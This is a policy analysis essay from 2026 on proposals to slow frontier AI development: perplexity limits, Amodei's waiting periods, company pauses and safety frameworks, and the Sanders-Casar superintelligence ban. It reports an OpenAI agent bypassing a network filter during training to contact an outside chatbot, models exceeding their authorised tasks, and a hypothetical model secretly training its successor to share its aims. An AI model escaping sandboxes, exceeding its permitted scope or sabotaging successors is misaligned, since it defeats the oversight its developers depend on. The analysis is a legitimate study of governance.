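A limit on the score has one big practical advantage over a limit on a skill such as hacking: developers can estimate the score in advance. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained models with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4 and measured their loss on its internal code. It then fitted this curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows and the loss approaches c. Engineers used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began, and the prediction was very close. An inspector could ask for such a forecast before a large run, when there are no weights yet to steal or publish.

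The constant c represents the part of the text that no model could predict. Nobody knows its value for OpenAI's code, which makes it hard to space out successive limits. If this floor were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what remained. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so evenly spaced limits would probably allow increasingly large leaps.

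### Why different developers' scores do not match

OpenAI's scores are averages per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. One tokeniser, the program that splits the text, might treat "unlocking" as one token, while another might treat it as three. A model that uses smaller tokens makes more predictions for the same text, so it can get a lower average without predicting the text any better. Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary size is enough to reduce perplexity.

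Suppose two models read the same file, and each has a total loss of 1,170, adding up the losses on all its tokens. The first model's tokeniser splits the file into 1,300 tokens and the second model's into 1,800:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the file | 1,170 | 1,170 |
| Number of tokens | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Size of the file | 5,200 bytes | 5,200 bytes |
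| Loss per byte | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Under a limit of 0.70 per token, the second developer would be in breach and the first would be well within the limit, even though their models predict the file equally well. Dividing the total loss by the file's size in bytes removes the difference, because that size doesn't depend on the tokeniser. Engineers usually convert the result to bits per byte by dividing it by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), which gives 0.325 for both models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this unit for comparisons between companies. Microsoft did not need it for its own figure because it uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI.

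As soon as OpenAI published its essay, David Manheim (2026) pointed out a problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted comparison would place Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, but Manheim was partly objecting to how OpenAI had acted. He argued that a company that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

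Loss per byte still depends on which text is used for the test. A company that trains heavily on code will do better on a test made of code than an equally capable company that trains mostly on prose. Suleyman said that developers would also need different test sets, since few of them can expect access to OpenAI's. A common limit would require a varied collection of text that no participant had trained on, and someone they all trusted to keep it secret.

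### How a developer could cheat

This limit would give companies a reason to make their models look worse than they are, the opposite of their incentive on ordinary benchmarks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher who commented on Manheim's post, thinks it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. As a rough illustration, suppose a model would otherwise have an average loss of 0.68, but its developer makes it assign a probability of about two in a billion to any token containing a Z. Its loss on each such token in the test is then about 20. If those tokens make up 1% of the text, the average loss rises to about 0.87, close to GPT-4's, though users would hardly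 notice the missing letter.

An inspector could easily catch a trick this crude by looking at the losses on individual tokens. Subtler sabotage spread over thousands of rare tokens would be harder to spot, and a test that produced only an average would not reveal it. Manheim grants that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset is trivial, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate. Larsen and colleagues likewise consider the score harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. The possibility of cheating is therefore a reason to give inspectors the weights and a secret test, but it does not by itself defeat the limit.

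### Progress after pretraining

A more serious weakness is that the limit, like a compute cap that counts only pretraining, misses what developers do to a model afterwards. Pachocki himself says that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz thinks the measure misses at least half of what matters. On OpenAI's graph, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though almost three years separate them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, including its first reasoning models.

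In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure this effect by comparing open-weight models' results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with the perplexity of their base models. He estimates that reasoning models with the same base perplexity still became more capable over time, at about 52% of the rate of the best open-weight models overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). The result was similar for code, web text and a mixture of other training text.

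If the same holds under a limit, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A gain that would otherwise take a year would take about 23 months, or between 16 and 34 months across Ivanov's range. He warns that the result may not transfer to closed models, especially once a cap leaves post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Developers would then put more money and staff into those methods, which could speed up progress, but they might run out of easy gains on a fixed base model. Nobody has data on which effect would be stronger.

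OpenAI answers that perplexity would be one measurement among several. That helps only if the other measurements can also stop development. For example, if a developer may keep improving a model through post-training until it fails a hacking test, the hacking test is what limits the model's abilities in practice. The rule would also have to define where pretraining ends, because a developer at the limit could continue training on ordinary text and call it post-training. Pachocki acknowledges that newer methods can blur the line between the two phases. Inspectors could partly solve this by testing the model at several points during training, not only at one the developer chooses.

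Still, the limit handles gains in compute efficiency better than a compute cap does. A member of the evaluation group METR who posts as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, welcomed the measure because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from such gains.

### Research that builds up behind a limit

Developers could obey the limit and still learn how to train much better models. They could test new methods on small models that stay well within the limit, then use the kind of curve described above to estimate how a large model would perform. Stein-Perlman objects that this knowledge would accumulate throughout the pause. He expects that if China stole it, the pause would probably end suddenly, and everyone would be able to make a large jump in capability. He prefers compute caps, and his second choice is to require developers to wait before using their models.

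OpenAI's recent history may be an example. Its scores fell steeply in 2026 after years of little change. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with a smaller contribution from automation. The simplest explanation, according to an anonymous LessWrong commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use far more computing power. The commenter does not claim that this is certain. If the explanation is right, a delay in training large models postpones the gains from research, and developers can get many of them within a few months after the delay ends.

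A staged rule reduces this danger if everyone follows it. Once developers meet the first condition, they may go only as far as the second limit, however much research they have saved up. But the accumulated knowledge would make cheating more rewarding and a collapse of the agreement more abrupt. Any company outside the agreement that managed to copy that knowledge would also benefit. Manheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is inadequate and would rather stop all training until developers have agreed on rules.

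Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of the limit, in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would be worthwhile, though less so than other ways of slowing down, and that it could be part of a larger set of rules. That seems fair, since the limit would slow one important source of progress but would be much more useful alongside restrictions on compute or AI research.

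### A limit without a number

Neither the essay nor the statement of 30 November gives a value for the first limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki also set no date for it. OpenAI already has a model at about 0.76, so a limit above that would require it to withdraw the model or accept an exception for itself. A limit of 0.70 would leave OpenAI a little room and give Microsoft, at 0.819, about twice as much. Companies behind the leader could keep advancing until they also reached the limit, which would erode the leader's lead and gives companies that are ahead a reason to delay agreeing on a number.

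The condition for moving on is almost as vague. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not define the milestone or specify how to measure it or who would verify it. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" could mean a tool that catches nearly all attempts at deception or merely a newer product. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If that doubt is correct, a strict condition would turn the first limit into an indefinite stop.

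Altman and Brockman also do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Since the test requires access to a model's predictions, the checker would have to either run the closed model or trust its developer to report honestly. OpenAI could decline to train a better predictor, much as it paused some of its work in September, but Altman and Brockman propose a common limit and give no number at which OpenAI would stop alone.

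So far, publishing scores has broader support than a limit does. Microsoft promised to share its pretraining progress, but that does not commit it to stopping at any point. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer agreeing to the proposal in OpenAI's post or in TechCrunch's report on it. Anthropic's silence is hard to interpret. The company has said it prefers tests of capability, but Mowshowitz notes that securities law may prevent it from releasing comparable numbers until at least 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends.

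### What the limit would mean for open weights

Pachocki, Altman and Brockman do not discuss open-weight models. Hindustan Times raised a question about the developers of these models, and it is still open because no report has named such a developer that agreed to a cap.

In one respect, open-weight models are the easiest to check. Anyone who downloads a base model can run it on a chosen text, record the probabilities and calculate the score, as Ivanov did for his study. The owner of a secret test could do this without showing the test to the developer or asking for cooperation. The main technical obstacle is that some developers publish only a post-trained version. Post-training can change how well a model predicts ordinary text, and so hide the base model's score.

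But the public can take this measurement only after release, when it is too late to withhold a model that exceeds the limit. An inspector who wanted to act earlier would need the developer's forecast or access to the model during training, and a developer that has not joined the agreement has no reason to provide either.

Models that comply with the limit also become more capable after release. Anyone with the weights can apply new post-training methods, and Ivanov's estimate suggests that such methods account for about half of recent progress among open-weight models. If a developer outside the agreement published a base model that broke the limit, everyone could build on it, including the companies that had promised not to train such a model.

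## Waiting periods and safety conditions between stages

Under the law Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026, companies could keep building stronger models, but they would have to wait before using each one to build the next. The government could also stop a model whose safeguards were too weak for its abilities. A perplexity limit, by contrast, would stop developers from training a model beyond a certain level.

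### Amodei's two essays

In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next models. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

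He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators about the same access as its employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working in their offices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need help from their governments, since such agreements between competitors can raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

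The November essay outlines a law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, names its five principles, and Mynavi News describes what each would require:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before they release it. They would publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed outside body would test and audit frontier models. The authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk.
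3. Independent evaluators inside each company would check its safety practices.
4. Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

States could pass stricter laws in most areas. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through negligence.

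Amodei had asked for less in June. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes his plan for compulsory outside tests of models above a compute threshold, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The plan would have let the government block deployment, but it did not cover training. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the summer's incidents happened during development and testing, before the public had access to the models. A rule that applied only at release would have missed them.

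### How a waiting period slows progress

The wait is meant to keep people involved in a process that AI increasingly speeds up. Independent evaluators from METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that the company's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

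Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to the Turkish news report *Anthropic CEO'su Amodei, yapay zeka mevzuatı için 5 ilke ve 60-90 gün*. A company's researchers would have that time to study the new model and could keep working with older ones. An agency could extend the wait.

A simple calculation shows why the length matters. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the best model researchers may use, and that they may only use models at least w months old. Capability A then grows according to this equation:

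A′(t) = k × A(t − w)

The left side is the rate at which capability is rising now, and the constant k is how fast research would go without a wait. Capability still grows exponentially, but at a lower rate r, which satisfies r = k × e^(−rw). The table shows how long capability takes to double with a wait if it would otherwise double every four months or every month.

| Wait | Doubling time, if 4 months without a wait | Doubling time, if 1 month without a wait |
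|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 60 days | 5.2 months | 2.0 months |
| 90 days | 5.7 months | 2.4 months |
| 9 months | 8.4 months | 4.3 months |

A wait therefore has the strongest effect when AI is improving itself fastest, as it should. But none of these waits stops exponential growth, and a 14-day wait hardly slows it. The calculation probably overstates the effect of a wait today, because people still do much of the research and a shortage of chips limits how many experiments they can run.

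The law's wording could weaken the wait further. If only a "much more capable" model triggers the wait, a company might avoid it by training a series of slightly better models. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. Companies could also use a partly trained model for research before training officially ends, unless the law covered unfinished versions.

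### The older-models rule

The AI Futures Project would apply the same mechanism more strictly. It suggests waiting perhaps nine months before a model may assist AI research. The government could instead ban models above a certain score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from this work, though the group considers this more complicated.

One purpose of the delay is to prevent sabotage. A sufficiently capable model that helps with AI research might secretly train its successor to share its aims, and the rule would make companies wait longer before relying on such a model. Companies would also probably release models to the public before using them for their own research. The group thinks this would help society respond, because the most powerful systems would no longer stay hidden inside a few laboratories for months.

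The group expects the rule to slow progress less than its proposed compute quotas would at low levels of capability, and more at high levels. It argues that people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have little reason to object, because the rule would have little effect if they are right. The rule would indeed have little effect on progress in that case, but companies would still have to pay for the inspections.

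Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them. As with the compute quotas, it is hard to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable. Amodei's waiting period has a similar exception, so its inspectors would face the same problem.

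### Blocking a model until it is safer

A waiting period ends even if nobody has learned anything about the model, but under Amodei's fifth principle, a company would have to improve its safeguards before continuing. The Turkish report quotes him as saying he has warmed to this approach because it rewards companies more directly for making models safer. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes the condition as "corresponding improvements in safety and security". The law's strictness would depend almost entirely on how officials interpreted that phrase.

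The AI Futures Project has proposed a condition of this kind, a maximum risk for each company, and given example figures for it. In the example, going at full speed from AI that can do all programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes a year and a half and carries a 75% risk of an irreversible takeover by AI. Regulation reduces the risk to about 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. The group calls this limit enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

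A monthly risk limit also allows more total risk the longer development takes. Three companies that each run a 1% risk a month for 18 months carry a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. If regulation stretched the same path to 30 months, the same limit would allow a total of about 60%. The government would have to lower the monthly limit as companies slowed down, or the slower path could end up more dangerous than the example assumes.

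A judgement about safety also gives officials room to punish a company they dislike, which is harder with a waiting period that applies to everyone. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* describes how, in June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model shortly after a row between the company and the Pentagon. The controls at first covered only foreigners, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic changed the model's protections. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers.

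The American government can therefore already stop a model in practice, and Amodei's law would require it to follow fixed procedures when doing so. Mint accepts a period of testing and a gradual release, but warns against holding models back for long. If regulators kept several generations of models from the public and then released them, people would have to adapt to a sudden jump in capability, and the few with early access would have gained great power in the meantime. The older-models rule would reduce that danger because it delays research inside the company but not public release.

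### The pauses and delays of 2026

Companies have imposed several of these restrictions on themselves. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. On 9 June it released Fable, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's largest pauses followed security failures. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), Axios reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (post-training by reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic also reported pauses, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

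On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A wider pause in training followed. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), linked the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the tasks its users had authorised.

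| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped or delayed | When work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | After two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | After several weeks for the training environments |
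| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Once OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new release date |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | January 2027 at the earliest |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Research use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training ends |

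Anthropic says no incident prompted its November delay in pretraining a new model. It wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve the model's alignment. It will postpone pretraining again if it is dissatisfied in January. Smaller research projects continue. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company also put off general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic also delayed internal use of one frontier model.

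Anthropic's 14-day wait is an experiment that covers only models that advance the frontier. Security and safety researchers may use such a model as soon as the company approves it for internal work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research is exempt and has not said that anyone will record which jobs use the new model. The evaluators already inside the company could keep that record, and their reports would make the trial much more informative.

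Both companies still released new models, as the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

### Company safety frameworks

The leading laboratories had promised to stop under certain conditions well before 2026. Their published safety frameworks list dangerous abilities, describe how each laboratory will test for them, and set out the safeguards it needs if a model has them. A laboratory is to stop if its model reaches a threshold and the safeguards are not in place.

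Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to levels of capability, and committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out in *ryan greenblatt's shortform* that the security required at ASL-3 has to be good enough for even the most capable model below the ASL-4 threshold. Widely spaced thresholds can therefore leave the most capable models at each level poorly protected.

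OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. In February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In August it paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra because the controls were inadequate. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached Critical, and two days later it began to release the model, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. So the framework delayed some work and restricted access, but OpenAI still released a model that had crossed the highest threshold.

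The companies also judge their own compliance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves the risk assessment before a more powerful training run, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that draws on the November essay. At OpenAI, the company's leaders decide with advice from an internal safety group. Even if these people are conscientious, their employer loses money and time when they withhold approval.

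Anthropic weakened its promise in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. OpenAI had similarly written in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

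These changes are good evidence that competition weakens voluntary limits. The original pledge would have mattered most when Anthropic had to stop while a rival was close behind, and the new policy lets it continue in that case. The company's lobbying is further evidence. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, according to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for much broader powers.

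Yet companies did stop work in 2026, sometimes when their policies did not require it. Anthropic delayed pretraining even though, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Its shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise is weak evidence of how investors view the delay, because index funds also had to buy the shares, but it does not suggest that companies always lose investors' support when they take safety measures.

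Competition can also spread good practice. Amodei says that when new employees joined because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in it. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators after Anthropic did. But admitting evaluators burdens a company far less than a long pause, so this example doesn't show that rivals would also copy a pause.

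Competition seems to have weakened open-ended promises more than short pauses in response to a known problem. The pauses with a known end lasted weeks, and no company has yet stopped training long enough for rivals to overtake it. Amodei does not want to rely on voluntary limits. He thinks one company breaking its commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

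### Too weak, or too convenient for the leaders

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, considers the proposed waits too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration. The doubling times above support him on the waiting period. But the plan would also let the authorities block training, which could stop an acceleration completely if they set strict conditions. Amodei's outline does not specify those conditions.

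Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that anyone can set safety conditions well. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one by one could give companies official approval to continue doing something dangerous. In August, the AI Futures Project had described risk assessment as its best guess at the ideal system, though it warned that a poor version could crowd out rules that are harder to manipulate. The disagreement is largely about whether competent assessors will exist in time. If they don't, a fixed wait has the advantage that an inspector can check it using only the dates and a record of how the company used the model.

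Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the October draft is the only federal bill the company has supported, and he wants someone to write the law Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic endorses it. Representative Greg Casar would rather ban superintelligence altogether.

Other critics think the plan suits Anthropic too well. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argues, according to Freedom Bunker, that large laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off. Tech Trenches argues that a newcomer approaching the frontier would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators as Anthropic, which raised $81 billion on the stock market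 in November. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown and thinks companies can make their own systems safe.

Amodei answers that the rules would apply only to companies at or fairly near the frontier. That would spare most small companies, but not a challenger that was about to catch up. The tests and evaluators would probably favour large companies, since they would cost no less for a company with less revenue. But if officials measured "much more capable" against the best existing models, the waiting period would apply most often to the leader, while a follower that matched it could use its new model immediately. A wait of 60 to 90 days could then take away much of a lead that lasts only a few months.

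### Which developers would have to comply

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, as Masnick (2026) notes in *ai safety*. OpenAI's pauses and each company's safety framework also apply only to the company that adopted them. An open-weight developer would face such a limit only if it chose to adopt one.

Amodei's law and the older-models rule would cover leading American companies. Reports of Amodei's principles mention no exemption for open weights, so an American company near the frontier would have to comply even if it published its models. Smaller American developers would be exempt, and Chinese ones would be outside the law's reach. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he would tighten export controls to protect that lead.

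Publishing weights would also undermine the wait for companies that do comply. Suppose an American company released a new open-weight model on the day it finished training. The company could not use the model to build a successor for up to 90 days, but a competitor in another country could download it and start immediately. Under the older-models rule, that competitor would have nine months to do research that the model's developer could not. The developer of a closed model could at least try to refuse customers who used it for AI research. The company would have to delay publishing an open-weight model until the wait ended for the wait to have its intended effect. The authorities could require this delay through their power to block a release, but after publication they could no longer impose a wait on people who had downloaded the weights.

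## Bans on particular capabilities, and what public weights do to them

Amodei's waiting period would slow the building of more capable models, whatever those models can do. A capability ban targets a particular ability, so lawmakers don't have to guess what amount of compute or perplexity score will prove dangerous. But they do have to define the ability precisely enough to test for it. Also, anyone who downloads a published model can change what it can do.

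### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

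The sponsors had used different words when they announced the bill three weeks earlier. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, so matching it would no longer be enough. The release also drops the phrase about easy modification. That phrase would have mattered a great deal for open-weight models because it covers what a downloader could turn a model into. Without it, a developer could argue that only the version it published is relevant.

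The bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. An earlier announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also mentioned subverting shutdown commands. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

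Only the pause is a staged restriction. It would apply immediately to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A future government that disliked the rules could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would have to get a charter to build or sell advanced AI, submit plans before development, and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

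Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the pause's threshold of 10²⁵, so a developer could continue to train and publish models of that size unless they had a banned ability. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold for advanced systems ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket. That bill would set up a federal testing programme instead of a ban. The Secretary of Energy would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

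The Sanders-Casar ban would apply to individuals as well as companies. It would cover developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing banned systems, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. Companies could lose their intellectual property and face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business.

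The sponsors' summaries mention no exemption or special rule for open-weight models. Under the wording Tom's Guide describes, publishing the weights of a banned system would be an offence, and downloading them might be too. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. A company could obey such an order for a model on its own servers, but nobody could carry it out for copies in other countries. The bill instructs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but export controls on chips would not recall weights that have already been published.

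Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' September release supports this objection, since it says AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Casar responds to fears of a general ban by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. The department could reconcile these positions by counting each ability only above a high level, but that level would then determine what the law bans. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points to the same difficulty with superintelligence, since regulators would have to decide when improvement across enough different abilities becomes unacceptable.

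The bill has some support inside the industry, including from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wants a more measured approach. Common Dreams quotes Amodei as saying that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

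### The superintelligence statement and the call for red lines

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a similar ban in a single sentence that names no regulator, test or penalty, leaving those details to governments. A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement as one of its reasons for a different measure, a moratorium on building AI data centres.

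Proposals to ban superintelligence define it differently. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's statement describes AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues require a system to be smarter than humans at all such tasks, while the Sanders-Casar bill requires this only in most domains. Suppose testers compare a system with ordinary adults on 100 mental tasks, and it does better on 60, equally well on 25 and worse on 15. The Sanders-Casar bill would probably ban it, but the other two definitions would not cover it. If the testers instead compared the system with the leading expert in each field, it might do better on only 20 tasks, and none of the three definitions would cover it.

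Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) avoids some of this problem by reading the statement as a ban on any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence, at least under conditions like today's. A regulator could then find a violation before a superintelligent system existed, but would have to estimate the chance that a training run would produce one. He added that the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence for years, so on their own view a reasonable version would hardly affect development in the meantime. That is less reassuring now that the leading companies are warning about recursive self-improvement. His reading would also probably spare an open-weight developer whose model someone else later improved, because the proximate cause would be the later training.

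The Global Call for AI Red Lines takes a broader approach. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. The signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it, and to enforce the agreement. The British prime minister's proposed compact would come almost a year after that deadline.

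The call contains no fixed list of red lines, but its organisers suggest several. Some concern uses, such as giving AI control over nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern abilities, such as a system that can copy or substantially improve itself without human authorisation, or one that people cannot immediately shut down. Another would ban the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. This last proposal applies most directly to open weights, because it treats release itself as the dangerous act.

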